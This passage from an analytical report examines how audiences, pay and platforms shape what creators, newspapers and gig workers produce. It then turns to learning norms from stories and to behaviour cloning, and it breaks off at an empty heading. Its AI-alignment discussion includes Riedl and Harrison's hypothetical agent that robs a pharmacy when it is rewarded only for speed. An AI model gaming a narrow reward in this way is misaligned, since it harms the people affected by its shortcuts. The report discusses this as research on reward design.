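At the average estimates, the "intrinsic" term is worth 0.69 to a user with no followers and 2.40 to a user with 109, so about 70% of the second figure depends on having an audience. The model mostly divides the audience component into the pleasure of being heard and the pleasure of being followed.

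Perhaps the nearest thing to a personal component is the net utility of posting with no followers, 0.690 − 5.075, or about −4.4. Taken literally, this means the average user would tweet on about one day in eighty if they had no followers. That number deserves little trust, because people without followers can still hope that somebody finds their public tweets, and because the cost of posting already includes any private enjoyment as an offset. Someone who loves writing tweets for their own sake would appear to have a lower cost of posting.

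The average estimates are also hard to reconcile with the experiment. Raising a user from 109 followers to 209 increases the "intrinsic" term by about 0.45. By a rough calculation, the value of the followers that a tweet attracts falls by only 0.05, or by 0.2 on days when the user also follows somebody. The average user in the fourth group should therefore have tweeted more, but 14 out of 20 tweeted less. The model allows each user their own values, so users with other tastes could behave differently. But the checks Toubia and Stephen report cover how often people posted, not whether the model reproduces the rise in one group and the fall in the other.

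### The assumptions behind the split

A user might not care about gaining followers but feel more exposed as her audience grows, and so enjoy tweeting less. She would cut back after the experiment, as the fourth group did. Toubia and Stephen's model requires the pleasure of posting to stay level or rise with the number of followers, so it can only explain her behaviour as the result of a wish for stature that her new followers have partly satisfied.

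Researchers cannot use the experiment to distinguish the shy woman from a real stature-seeker, just as they cannot tell from videos alone whether a performer likes treehouses or subscribers. If posting stopped attracting followers, the stature-seeker would post less, while the shy woman would carry on. The predicted fall of 5 percentage points therefore comes partly from leaving shy people out of the model.

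The split also depends on the assumption that each extra follower adds less stature than the last (concavity). This is plausible for most people, but it may not hold for those with few followers. Someone with 19 followers might think popularity is out of reach, and only start competing when she has 119 and her friends have 200. She would then tweet more because of her image, but the model would attribute the increase to her love of broadcasting. The data could not have contradicted concavity, because Toubia and Stephen capped the exponent on image at 0.6, and any exponent below 1 makes the curve concave. The average estimate of 0.329 is well under the cap, which is some evidence that a concave curve fits better than a nearly straight one, but it does not rule out a curve that steepens before it flattens.

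Another assumption is that everyone has correct beliefs about how posting affects their following. The experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because a user who goes from 19 followers to over 100 in less than two months may well conclude that her tweets are attracting followers, and tweet more to attract more. In that case, the second group's increase came from the image motive, and the simple comparison between the two motives gives the wrong answer.

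Even without the experiment, the average figures may not match what a particular user expects. People who tweet every day may gain followers because they are funny or well known, and a dull user with the same number of followers may know that her tweets don't attract followers. If she tweets anyway, the model will overestimate her interest in followers.

Finally, the model holds each user's tastes fixed for all 160 days. If new followers made people enjoy having an audience more, some of the second group's increase reflects a taste they did not have before. Toubia and Stephen could have checked this by later removing the fake followers and seeing whether posting returned to its old level.

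### Exposure, money and reputation on YouTube

Toubia and Stephen chose users who earned nothing, so they did not have to separate admiration from income as motives. Tang, Gu and Whinston (2011) tried to separate the two in *Content Contribution under Revenue Sharing and Reputation Concern in Social Media*. They followed 914 of YouTube's top 1,000 video providers and 381 randomly chosen ones from June 2010 to August 2011. Their dynamic model distinguishes short-term payoffs, which are based on a share of advertising revenue, from long-term payoffs, which come from reputation.

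An earlier version of *Content Contribution for Revenue Sharing and Reputation* (2012) found that both top and ordinary providers valued new subscribers as much as new video views. When it came to accumulated totals, top providers cared more about subscribers and ordinary providers more about views. The journal version names three motives (exposure, shared revenue and reputation) and concludes that all three drive contributions and that contributors think ahead.

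The three motives, exposure, reputation and shared revenue, all depend on viewers. In this report, the first two belong to the audience component and the third to the platform component, so even perfect estimates of all three would not show what anyone would film for its own sake.

Exposure and advertising revenue both grow with views, so the most useful way to separate them is to compare contributors in a revenue-sharing programme, who receive the money, with those outside it, who don't. Suppose a thousand views are worth 0.06 to contributors outside the programme and 0.10 to those inside it. If both groups value exposure equally, the income is worth 0.04. But people who apply may be unusually keen on attention as well as money. If exposure is worth 0.08 to members, the income is worth only 0.02, half the estimate from the comparison. Assigning places in the programme by lottery would remove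 this problem, but Tang and colleagues had to rely on YouTubers' behaviour under ordinary conditions.

The desire for reputation is difficult to isolate as a motive because reputation also leads to views. In an earlier study of 11,000 YouTube videos and channels, *Reputation Formation in Online Social Media* (2009), Tang and colleagues found that people who watched a video then visited the channel, channel visits led to subscriptions, and subscriptions influenced later views. A YouTuber who wants only money therefore has good reason to want subscribers.

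A dynamic model can subtract the value of the later views a subscriber brings, but only if the modeler knows how many the YouTuber expects. Suppose a subscriber brings 50 future views and the YouTuber expects 100. If she earns 0.1 per thousand views, she will value the subscriber at 0.01 when the views are worth 0.005. An observer who assumes her expectation is correct will attribute the other 0.005 to a desire for reputation, although she was only too optimistic about her income.

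Changing tastes are a bigger worry here than on Twitter because the data span 14 months and total views can only go up. Anything else that grows steadily during that time, such as skill, habit or enjoyment of filming, can be mistaken for a response to total views. Someone who makes more videos because she has grown to love editing may seem to be motivated by her million views.

The difference between top and ordinary providers also has more than one possible explanation. Success might teach people to value subscribers, or people who value subscribers might work harder to get them and so reach the top. Because the model's terms are tied to views and subscribers, the difference might also reflect how well each group understands what subscribers are worth.

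### Choosing what to make

How often someone posts can reveal little about their motives. When the treehouse builder lost her pay but kept her viewers, her share of builds fell from 82% to 62%. If she kept releasing one video a week, someone modelling only her posting frequency would see no change and conclude that she didn't care about money. In the Kenyan newsroom, the same method would have detected the fall in output under pay per click but missed the shift towards politics. Toubia and Stephen collected only the number of tweets, not their text, so they could not have noticed if users with more followers had begun telling more jokes.

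*A Structural Model of Employee Behavioral Dynamics in Enterprise Social Media* (Huang, Singh and Ghose, 2015) does include subject matter in its model of blogging within a company, distinguishing work-related from leisure-related content. An employee's choice of subject is more informative than her choice to post at all, because two posts on different subjects may take much the same effort. The choice between them then depends mainly on how much each subject interests her and what reactions it brings. An employee who writes about databases may love databases or may want her manager to notice her. Separating these motives would still require a change in who reads the blog or in what it can do for her career.

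More recent work has not solved this problem. Kim (2026), in *A Structural Model of Rewards Programs on Digital Platforms*, studies a Korean livestreaming service where streamers earn tips from viewers and compete in tournaments for a discount on the platform's commission. Kim collected data on streamers' effort and revenue from tracking websites. He or she then estimated a dynamic game, in which each streamer's best choice depends on what the others do, to predict how changes to the rewards programme would affect streamers and the platform's revenue. The platform's published commission rules are easier to model than a creator's guesses about a ranking algorithm. But tips are both money and a sign of approval, so revenue alone cannot show which of the two a streamer is working for. Effort data have the same limitation as posting frequency, because a streamer can work the same hours while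 changing what she does on camera.

Researchers can avoid estimating separate motives by assuming there is only one. *A Dynamic Competitive Analysis of Content Production and Link Formation of Internet Content Developers* (Ma, 2016) models people who write for revenue-sharing websites and assumes that each of them maximises viewership over time, minus costs. This is a sensible simplification for studying competition between writers, but it means the model can represent a writer who would cover steam trains even without readers only as someone with an unusually low cost of writing about them.

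## Evidence gathered away from the audience

Structural models depend heavily on assumptions because every post they try to explain had an audience. Looking at what people do when they expect no viewers is a more direct way to learn about the personal component. However, somebody is still watching or paying even in the cases that seem to qualify, such as unpublished footage, chores filmed for robot makers, private likes and confidential interviews.

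### Footage that viewers never saw

Some creators shoot hundreds of hours of video a year, and much of it never goes online. Bloomberg's *YouTubers are selling their unused video footage to AI companies* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and others were buying such footage from hundreds of creators, mostly for $1 to $2 a minute. In October 2026 Newsflare, which published the cameraman's account of the pool builders, launched a division called Motion56 to license archive video to AI developers. Another new platform values footage at $4,000 to $7,500 an hour, according to No Film School's *Worried About AI Training on Your Videos?*, but those figures come from the platform's own rate card, not from actual sales.

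Creators still shot their unused footage for viewers. EMARKETER's *YouTube creators sign AI licensing contracts to cash in on unused footage* describes it as material that didn't make the final cut. A creator who tells the same joke in five takes doesn't yet know which one she will use. She performs all five for her audience, so her viewers influence the four takes she discards as much as the one she publishes.

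Looking only at the discards can also mislead. Suppose the treehouse builder films 60 builds and 40 repairs, then publishes all the builds and 13 of the repairs. Builds make up 82% of her channel, but an AI company that buys the discards gets 27 repairs and no builds, and might conclude that she never builds anything. Both sets together show that 60% of the projects she filmed were builds. That is closer to her private preference, but she still chose what to film with publication in mind.

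Raw footage is probably most useful for showing what happens between takes, when a cook may put down the knife and sit in the shade. Selling the footage could spoil even this evidence, because a creator who expects $2 for every extra minute has a reason to leave the camera running and keep doing something worth buying.

### Chores for hire

Robot developers need video of ordinary housework, so they pay people to do it with cameras strapped to their heads. These recordings have no fans or like buttons. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reports that one company, Micro1, receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries. It gives them filming instructions and a list of tasks, and expects at least 10 hours of video a week from each person.

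The camera requirements affect how people move. The firm Luel wants hands visible 95% of the time, and a reporter whose account appears on Longreads hunched over a cucumber so that the phone on their forehead could capture all ten fingers. *The Gig Workers who are Training Humanoid Robots at Home* (Michelle Kim, 2026) describes a Nigerian medical student who makes his bed slowly and carefully to keep his hands in the frame. Someone who saw only the recording could make the same mistake about him as about Touch Polin and her cassava.

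Reviewers can also change what people do. The Los Angeles Times article *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026) reports that Azzam and Samra Ahmed lost the payment for a cooking video because steam blocked the view. They have avoided cooking steamy dishes since, so their later recordings might suggest that they don't like stew. Another data company told the newspaper that only about half the footage it receives is usable, so workers have good reason to learn what reviewers accept.

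Firms differ in how much they direct people. Instawork told Salvador Arciga to clean his kitchen and narrate as he went. Sunain, which pays the Ahmeds, encourages people to behave naturally and jump between tasks, for example by stopping cooking to turn off a tap they hear running in the bathroom. Sunain's approach probably gives a better picture of life at home, though its workers still know that somebody will check the video.

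An observer can sometimes correct for the influence of pay more easily than for that of an audience. Luel offers $6.60 for an hour of any hands-on activity. If a woman spends that hour mending clothes instead of gardening, the money cannot explain her choice, because gardening would have earned the same. She might have chosen mending because it keeps her hands in view. Otherwise, her choice is decent evidence that she prefers mending to gardening, though not that she would do either without pay.

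Some people would clearly do the work anyway. Arciga said he needed to do his chores regardless, and having a clean kitchen counts towards the personal component. Inc. Russia, summarising a Business Insider report, mentions a man in Turkey who records himself repairing old aircraft engines in his own garage. He very likely enjoys the work, although robot makers want footage of unusual tasks and may pay more for it.

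People who don't know what a video is for may still perform for whoever they think will watch it. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in an Indian textile factory, said she had worn a GoPro three times without anyone telling her that the video would train robots. She can't have been performing for robot makers, but she may have thought her employer was checking her work, which would have given her the same reason to look busy as the shipyard workers who tightened bolts for the foreman. She is also paid $90 a month to pack aprons, so the recordings show how she does her job but not whether she likes it.

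### Likes that only the author can see

On 12 June 2024, X (formerly Twitter) stopped showing people which posts other users had liked. Until then, a teacher who liked an extremist's post risked a parent finding out. If that kind of worry had kept people from liking such posts, controversial accounts should have gained likes after the change.

In *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether reputationally risky posts received more likes after a platform hid who had liked them. They analyzed 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. They compared a riskier group, made up of politicians, political influencers, OnlyFans creators and people on a list of extremists, with actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers. Likes for the riskier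 group rose by 1% relative to the others, but the 95% interval (−2.3% to 4.4%) included zero. Likes also did not rise relative to reposts, which stayed public.

Chuai and colleagues call this a true null effect and set 1% as the smallest change that would matter, but their overall interval includes a rise of more than 4%. Many users may also not have noticed the change. In a survey of 203 American users, 46.5% said they first heard about it from the survey. If only half of users knew, and they gave risky posts 6% more likes, the total would rise by about 3%, which is within that interval.

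Respondents also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to like posts on various topics if their likes were public and if they were private. On six controversial topics, the average rating rose by 3.3 to 5.1 points when likes were private. For abortion, it rose from 35.5 to 40.3. Ratings for art and hunger charities did not clearly change, but the average for pop culture rose by 3.7 points.

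Chuai and colleagues conclude that individuals shifted slightly but the group averages did not, because the confidence intervals around the two averages overlap. This is a mistake, since the average of the individual changes equals the change in the average. The intervals are wide because people differ widely, and comparing each person with herself removes those differences. The survey therefore shows a small effect on what people say they would do. If the abortion ratings are treated as probabilities, public visibility lowers the utility of a like by roughly 0.2, far less than the 1.5 that viewers' reactions added to the treehouse builder's preference for builds. But these were hypothetical likes, and anyone asked the same question about both public and private likes can guess what the researchers expect.

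Private likes on X still have an audience, because the author of a post can see who liked it. Someone who wants a senator's attention still has the same reason to like the senator's posts. X can also still use likes to rank posts.

Private accounts have a similar limitation, since approved followers can still see the posts. Chuai and colleagues cite research showing that people switch their accounts between public and protected to control who sees their posts. They may well switch because of something they are about to post, so a difference between their public and protected posts does not measure the effect of the audience alone. The change to likes avoids this problem because X imposed it on everyone at once.

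### What a producer tells his staff

In 2024 somebody leaked a guide for new employees of the YouTuber MrBeast (Jimmy Donaldson). Fortune's *Youtube’s MrBeast looks for ‘obsessed’ employees* (2024) reports that the guide is 36 pages long and that Business Insider verified it with former staff. In the guide, *How To Succeed In MrBeast Production*, MrBeast tells employees to make "the best YOUTUBE videos possible", which he distinguishes from the funniest, best-looking or highest-quality ones. He says three metrics matter: how many people click on a video after seeing its thumbnail, how long they watch on average, and what percentage of the video they watch.

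One of his examples is close to a controlled comparison. He writes that spending 50 hours in ketchup would take about as much time and effort as spending 50 hours in his front yard, but that the ketchup video would easily be 100 times more viral. If he chose the ketchup, an observer could fairly safely attribute the choice to viewers' preferences, unless he also preferred it himself.

The guide is good evidence of the company's objective because employees can't give Donaldson what he wants if he misleads them about it. It also shows that the objective includes more than the three metrics. For one video, his team lifted a house into place with a crane, which he calls arguably illogical given the data. He did it because he thinks doing things no other YouTuber can do makes his videos seem special.

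Donaldson's own motives are harder to determine. Later in the guide he says that the goal of the content is to excite him, and that he won't film a video that doesn't. But he explains that he is excited by what he believes will make the audience happy. Even if he is sincere, this excitement would still belong to the audience component because it depends on people watching. He was also writing for employees, whom he wanted to be obsessed with YouTube. He offered them $1,000 to read the guide and pass a quiz, so he had reason to sound devoted to the work.

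### Private interviews

A confidential interview gives people less reason to impress the public. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of how much such interviews reveal. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The researchers then gave a language model different kinds of information about each person and had it predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a widely used questionnaire, and their choices in economic games with real money.

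| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The group's most common answer or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

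These figures come from a revised version of the study that uses a newer model. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a paper on simulating public reactions to policy, cites the earlier version's main result: the simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. In the revised version, the interview simulations reach 87% on that measure.

Park and colleagues did not build simulations from people's public posts, which would have been the most relevant comparison here. The short self-descriptions are the closest substitute, because people chose how to sum themselves up. These predicted survey answers no better than the group's most common answer did, but they were much shorter than the interviews, which averaged about 6,500 words. Length may not matter much, since a random fifth of each interview still gave 67.1% accuracy, but that is still about 1,300 words. The accuracy gap between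 the self-descriptions and the interviews is therefore weak evidence that people hide things when they describe themselves to others.

The participants were also talking to researchers who paid them $60, and they gave the same researchers their survey answers. If someone exaggerated her tolerance in both, the simulation would count as accurate for predicting the exaggeration. The games are a better test of what people do, and the interviews did not help there. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. They cite research in which concern for reputation increased generosity most among relatively selfish people. An observer would need to know about such differences to separate the personal component from the audience component.

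### The same choice, seen and unseen

The best design would have the same person make the same real choice with and without viewers. Suppose that before each job, a lottery decides whether the treehouse builder will publish a video of it or work with no camera. She learns the result and then chooses a build or a repair. The researchers pay her the same fee either way and find out only which she chose.

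She would choose builds in about 16 of 20 jobs with viewers and about 5 of 20 without. The jobs without viewers give an estimate of the personal component with a 95% interval from about −2 to 0, so 20 of them would be just about enough to show that she prefers repairs. The difference between the two sets measures the audience and platform components together. Separating them would take a third set of jobs, with viewers but no pay.

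Instawork pays $80 for two hours of footage. At that rate, 40 two-hour jobs would cost $3,200 per creator, or $320,000 for a hundred creators, and a treehouse would probably take longer than two hours. Successful creators would also want compensation for the videos they couldn't publish, and compensating a couple who earn $10,000 a month could be expensive. Reliably detecting an effect as small as the one in the survey on likes would take roughly 1,600 choices in each condition. Fifteen-minute tasks would cut the wages to $400 per creator, but they would reveal little about projects that take months.

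Even a well-funded experiment would not remove every audience. The creator would know that the researchers were counting her builds, and she might doubt that her choices would stay private. Identifying her only by a code number would help, but the researchers would still have to link her choices to one another. The unseen jobs would also show only her current tastes, which years of applause may have changed.

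The choice between a build and a repair also leaves out the option of doing neither, which many people would take if there were no camera. To find out whether the pool builders want to dig, researchers would have to offer them the same fee whether they dug or went home.

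## What performances reveal about audiences and platforms

The pool builders' videos are much better evidence of what people watch than of whether the crew likes digging. A crew that earns its income from views has good reason to find out what viewers want, and to stop building pools if nobody watches. The incentive to please viewers, which makes a performance poor evidence about the performer, can therefore make it useful for studying the audience.

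### When content is evidence of demand

Suppose a cook is deciding how many minutes of jokes, $c$, to put in each video. Left to herself she would include $n$ minutes. Her viewers want $t$ minutes, but she misjudges this by $e$ and believes they want $t+e$. Let $w$ be the weight she gives to pleasing viewers relative to pleasing herself. If she minds big departures from either target much more than small ones, she might choose the $c$ that minimises

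$$(c-n)^2 + w\,(c-t-e)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted average of what she wants and what she thinks they want:

$$c = \frac{n + w\,(t+e)}{1+w}$$

Now compare many cooks with different audiences. If $n$, $t$ and $e$ are unrelated, the share of the variation in jokes that comes from viewers' tastes is

$$\frac{w^2\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_n^2 + w^2(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2)}$$

The table shows this share when viewers' tastes have a variance of 1.

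| | Weight on viewers $w$ | Variance of cooks' own tastes | Variance of their errors | Share due to viewers' tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cooks depend more on viewers | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Cooks have more similar tastes | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cooks depend more on viewers but misjudge them | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |

Strong incentives therefore make the videos better evidence about viewers only if the cooks know what viewers want. In the last row, the cooks try hard to please viewers without knowing what they want.

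The audiences also have to differ. If every cook had the same viewers, differences between the videos would show nothing about what those viewers liked. The average video might still be informative, but only to an observer who knew what cooks like on average.

It matters less whether performers understand their audience when viewers' choices determine who keeps performing. The Kenyan writers were very bad at predicting how many people would read an article, yet under pay per click they still moved towards the topics that drew readers. A cook may not know why viewers like her jokes but carry on because her channel earns money, while cooks whose jokes viewers dislike give up. The channels that survive will then suit their viewers, even if nobody running them could explain why.

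### Newspapers and their readers

Newspaper owners and reporters, like performers, face a choice between what they would like to say and what sells. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured how closely the political slant of 429 American dailies followed their readers' politics.

They began with speeches in Congress in 2005 and picked the 1,000 phrases that best distinguished the two parties. Republicans, for example, said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said them 35 and 195 times. For each phrase $p$, they estimated how its share of a politician's language changed with the vote for George W. Bush in that politician's constituency, which gave an intercept $a_p$ and a slope $b_p$. A newspaper's slant is the Bush vote that best fits its own use of the phrases:

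$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_p b_p\,(f_p - a_p)}{\sum_p b_p^2}$$

Here $f_p$ is the phrase's share of the newspaper's total use of all 1,000 phrases. Phrases whose use doesn't vary with politicians' constituencies have a slope of zero, so they contribute nothing to the result. The result estimates how Republican the newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

Gentzkow and Shapiro next tested whether readers care about slant by comparing zip codes within the same market, where everyone is offered the same newspaper. Comparing cities would not have settled this, because a newspaper in a conservative city may have chosen its slant to suit the city. Right-leaning newspapers sold relatively better in zip codes where more political donors gave to Republicans, and left-leaning newspapers sold relatively worse there. From this they calculated the slant that would earn each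 newspaper the most money. It averaged 0.460, and newspapers' actual slant averaged 0.473, only slightly further right.

Slant also varied with the audience. The local newspaper's slant was about 0.015 higher where Bush's share of the vote was 10 percentage points higher. Newspapers can influence how people vote, so Gentzkow and Shapiro repeated the estimate using church attendance as an instrumental variable and got much the same result. Church attendance predicts voting but is unlikely to depend on the local newspaper.

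Owners seemed to matter far less than readers. Newspapers with the same owner resembled each other mostly because owners buy newspapers in similar places. Within states, readers' politics accounted for about 22% of the variation in slant and the owner's identity for about 4%, a figure that chance could explain. Owners' political donations did not predict slant either.

Reporters are harder to rule out as the source of a newspaper's slant. If they always shared their neighbours' politics, nobody could tell whether a newspaper was pleasing its readers or its staff. Gentzkow and Shapiro reply that a newspaper can hire from elsewhere. They estimate that moving one standard deviation (a typical difference between newspapers) away from the most profitable slant would cost about 18% of profits before fixed costs. Reporters' and editors' salaries are roughly 10% of those profits, so hiring suitable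 outsiders would be worthwhile unless they cost over 180% more than locals. However, the 18% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −2% to 38%. If the true loss were 5%, the threshold would be only 50%. Better evidence comes from stories written in the newspapers' Washington bureaus. Those reporters usually live in Washington, but the slant of their stories still followed the politics of readers back home. Many newspapers had no such bureau, so this test is also limited.

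Newspaper slant, by this measure, is a weak guide to readers' politics. Readers' politics explain about 19% of the variation in slant across the whole sample, so using slant to guess a market's vote would reduce the typical error by only about 10%. Much of the problem is noise in the measure. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, whose constituencies they knew, about 63% of the variation was noise. If the same is true of newspapers, readers' politics explain about half of the real variation, and a perfect measure of slant would reduce the error by almost 30%, which would be useful but would still leave most of the error.

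### When the owner changes

A change of owner is a more direct test, because the audience stays much the same. In 2019, Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain studied Sinclair Broadcast Group's 2017 purchase of 14 local television stations, ten of which produced their own news. Sinclair has a conservative reputation and already owned stations across the United States. Compared with rival stations in the same markets, the new Sinclair stations increased the share of coverage they gave to national politics by about three percentage points, a quarter of the usual share, and cut back on local politics. Their language also moved to the right by about one standard deviation, on a measure adapted from Gentzkow and Shapiro's.

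Viewers had apparently not been asking Sinclair's stations for more national politics or a shift to the right. Audiences for the news fell by about 2.5%, which chance could explain, and the data ruled out more than a small rise. An observer who took the new content as a sign of local taste would have been wrong. Saving money probably explains part of the change, because a segment about national politics can run on every station the company owns, while a report on the town council is of use to only one. Sinclair's stations also gave more time to scandals involving Donald Trump, which fits saving money better than partisanship. The rightward shift may still reflect what the owners believe.

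*Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 216 station purchases by three companies. Coverage of local events and politicians fell by around 10% after Sinclair bought a station, rose by a similar amount after Nexstar did, and did not clearly change after Gray did. Viewers hardly responded. Ratings rose somewhat at Nexstar's stations, but Martin and colleagues could not rule out that Sinclair's purchases had the same effect on ratings.

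Their explanation is that owners have more freedom when viewers don't react to changes in content, which means that $w$ is small in the cook's formula. People may watch the local news mainly for the weather and the sport, and put up with the politics. Newspaper readers could do the same, but the comparison between zip codes suggests that they were choosier. Viewers may also take longer to leave than the three months that Martin and McCrain could observe. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer had markedly smaller audiences than their local rivals, although those stations may have been less popular before Sinclair bought them.

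Both sets of results can be right. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated the average effect of owners, which one determined owner among dozens of indifferent ones would hardly change. Their measure also combines many topics, so it could miss an owner's influence on just one. They cite Gilens and Hertzman, who found that newspapers covered a 1996 telecommunications law more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. Few readers probably had strong feelings about that law, so owners could favour their own interests with little risk of losing readers.

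Creators usually own their channels, and viewers can leave a video with one swipe, so I expect creators' content to follow viewers' preferences more closely than a television station's does.

### Which viewers?

Even a creator who cares only about views gives the most weight to viewers whose decision to watch depends on what she makes. She has no reason to please people who will watch whatever she does, or people who never will.

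Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of readers makes this precise. In it, the log-odds that a household reads a newspaper fall with the square of the distance between the newspaper's slant and the household's ideal. Apply this to groups of viewers, and let group $z$ have $H_z$ members, of whom a share $S_z$ watch. The content that attracts the most viewers is then

$$y^* = \frac{\sum_z H_z\,S_z(1-S_z)\,\text{ideal}_z}{\sum_z H_z\,S_z(1-S_z)}$$

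The factor $S_z(1-S_z)$ is largest when half of a group watches and shrinks towards zero as the group becomes certain to watch or certain not to.

Suppose the cook has 1,000 fans, 95% of whom watch each video, and 1,000 casual viewers, 50% of whom do. The fans want no jokes and the casual viewers want ten minutes of them. The fans get a weight of 47.5 and the casual viewers 250, so she includes about 8.4 minutes of jokes. An observer would conclude that her viewers love jokes, even though about two-thirds of the people watching want none.

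Advertising rates also change the weights. If advertisers pay four times as much to reach a fan, she should multiply the fans' weight by four, and the best length falls to about 5.7 minutes (assuming the same shares still watch), even though nobody's taste in jokes has changed. Huong Raty aimed at foreign viewers because advertisers pay more for them, so his videos are better evidence of what foreigners want to see than of what Cambodians want to see. Viewers' patience with advertising can matter too, as it probably did for the YouTubers in Kerkhof's study who left mainstream topics.

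Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge that advertisers value some readers more than others. Their conclusions did not change when they let advertising revenue per reader vary with the characteristics of a zip code. This makes their findings about American newspapers in 2005 more credible, but a creator's viewers may differ much more in their value to advertisers, especially if they live in different countries.

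### Reactions and considered preferences

People may also watch things that they would rather not be shown. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how far what people view on Twitter differs from what they want to see. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking software would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

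Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with its engagement-based ranking than without it. Users in the study liked the ranked tweets only slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the unranked ones, by 0.18. The ranked political tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

A writer who used engagement to decide what to tweet about politics would tend to learn what people react to. If those tweets were angry, someone who studied them later might conclude that readers enjoy anger, although many readers would say they want less of it.

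Stated preferences can mislead an observer too, because a survey answer is also a small performance. Someone may tell researchers that she dislikes angry tweets because it sounds better. But when Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's stated preferences, hostility between the parties fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and people who were only trying to impress the researchers would presumably have rejected those as well. The re-ranking had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so it is a weak guide to what people would pick from the whole site.

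Different kinds of engagement also point to different preferences. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their own values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the ranking software promoted did not (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study Republicans showed a very slight match.

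Users mostly gave likes and reposts to posts that fitted their values. This tendency was much weaker for replies, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values, perhaps because people reply to argue. X's software reportedly gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the software therefore learns to show people posts they argue with. This is plausible, but they have not tested this causal claim, and their data on what people did after the survey include only 961 reactions from 149 users.

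A creator who picks fights on X may be responding to how the platform ranks posts more than to any demand for fights. If so, her posts are evidence about the platform. An observer could check by looking at what she publishes for similar readers on a platform that ranks by likes or delivers posts only to subscribers. If she is milder there, the ranking rule is a better explanation than her readers' tastes or her own temper.

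### Learning shared norms from stories

Some researchers have wanted to learn from what audiences expect. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed that a machine could learn a society's norms by reading its stories. In their example, an agent has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. If it is rewarded only for speed, it may rob the pharmacy. But in ordinary stories about such a trip, people wait in line and pay, so an agent rewarded for acting like the characters would learn to do the same.

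Whether or not the writers enjoy queueing, they know what readers will accept as normal behaviour, and the machine is supposed to learn that shared knowledge. Using many writers helps because their personal quirks tend to cancel out. In the cook's formula, averaging over many cooks removes the differences in $n$ and leaves what all their audiences have in common.

People seldom tell stories about uneventful trips to the pharmacy. Robberies are more exciting, so a machine that counted events in films might rate them as fairly common. Riedl and Harrison's approach can avoid this by asking people to write down how a trip to the pharmacy typically goes, but the machine then learns from commissioned descriptions instead of the stories people choose to tell. It also needs a way to identify which characters to copy, because it could easily choose wrongly when a story makes a bank robber charming.

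Agreement between stories is also weaker evidence of a norm than it looks. People may display a norm they no longer believe in, as in Ali and Bénabou's model. Writers also copy each other, as do creators competing under the same ranking rule, and averaging does not remove an influence they all share. In hundreds of pool videos, men dig with sticks and nobody uses a loader. A machine that treated this agreement as a norm would learn that swimming pools should be built by hand. Most people don't want their pools built that way, and if Newsflare's cameraman is right, the crews in the videos don't build them that way either.

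## What policies copied from performed video learn

A machine could learn to dig pools by hand by copying the men in the pool videos, without inferring any norm or goal. *Behaviour cloning* trains a model to predict what a person will do next from what has appeared on screen so far, and the model then acts on its predictions. The model isn't told what the person wanted, and the method includes no step for inferring it. Most of the evidence comes from video games, because the web has a lot of gameplay footage and researchers can run the trained model in the same game to see what it does.

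### Copying without a reward

Let $o_1,\dots,o_t$ be the frames up to time $t$, and $a_t$ the action the person took. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

$$-\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

This sum is large when the model gave the person's actions low probabilities. It is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often people took each action in the same situation. A clone of the treehouse builder would therefore choose a build 82% of the time, as she does in her videos.

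The clone's build rate would stay at 82% if builds brought half as many extra views, or if nobody were filming. The builder's own rate would drop to 56% in the first case and 27% in the second. The clone copied habits she formed because she wanted views, but it doesn't want views itself.

A clone of many people also gives the most weight to those who post most. Suppose ten full-time streamers each post 1,000 hours of a game and take the risky route 90% of the time, while 1,000 casual players each post one hour and take it 20% of the time. The average player takes the risky route about 21% of the time, but a clone trained on all the footage takes it about 84% of the time. The experiments on Twitter and Reddit found that attention leads people to post more, so viewers can influence a clone even if no player changes how they play.

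### Recovering the missing actions

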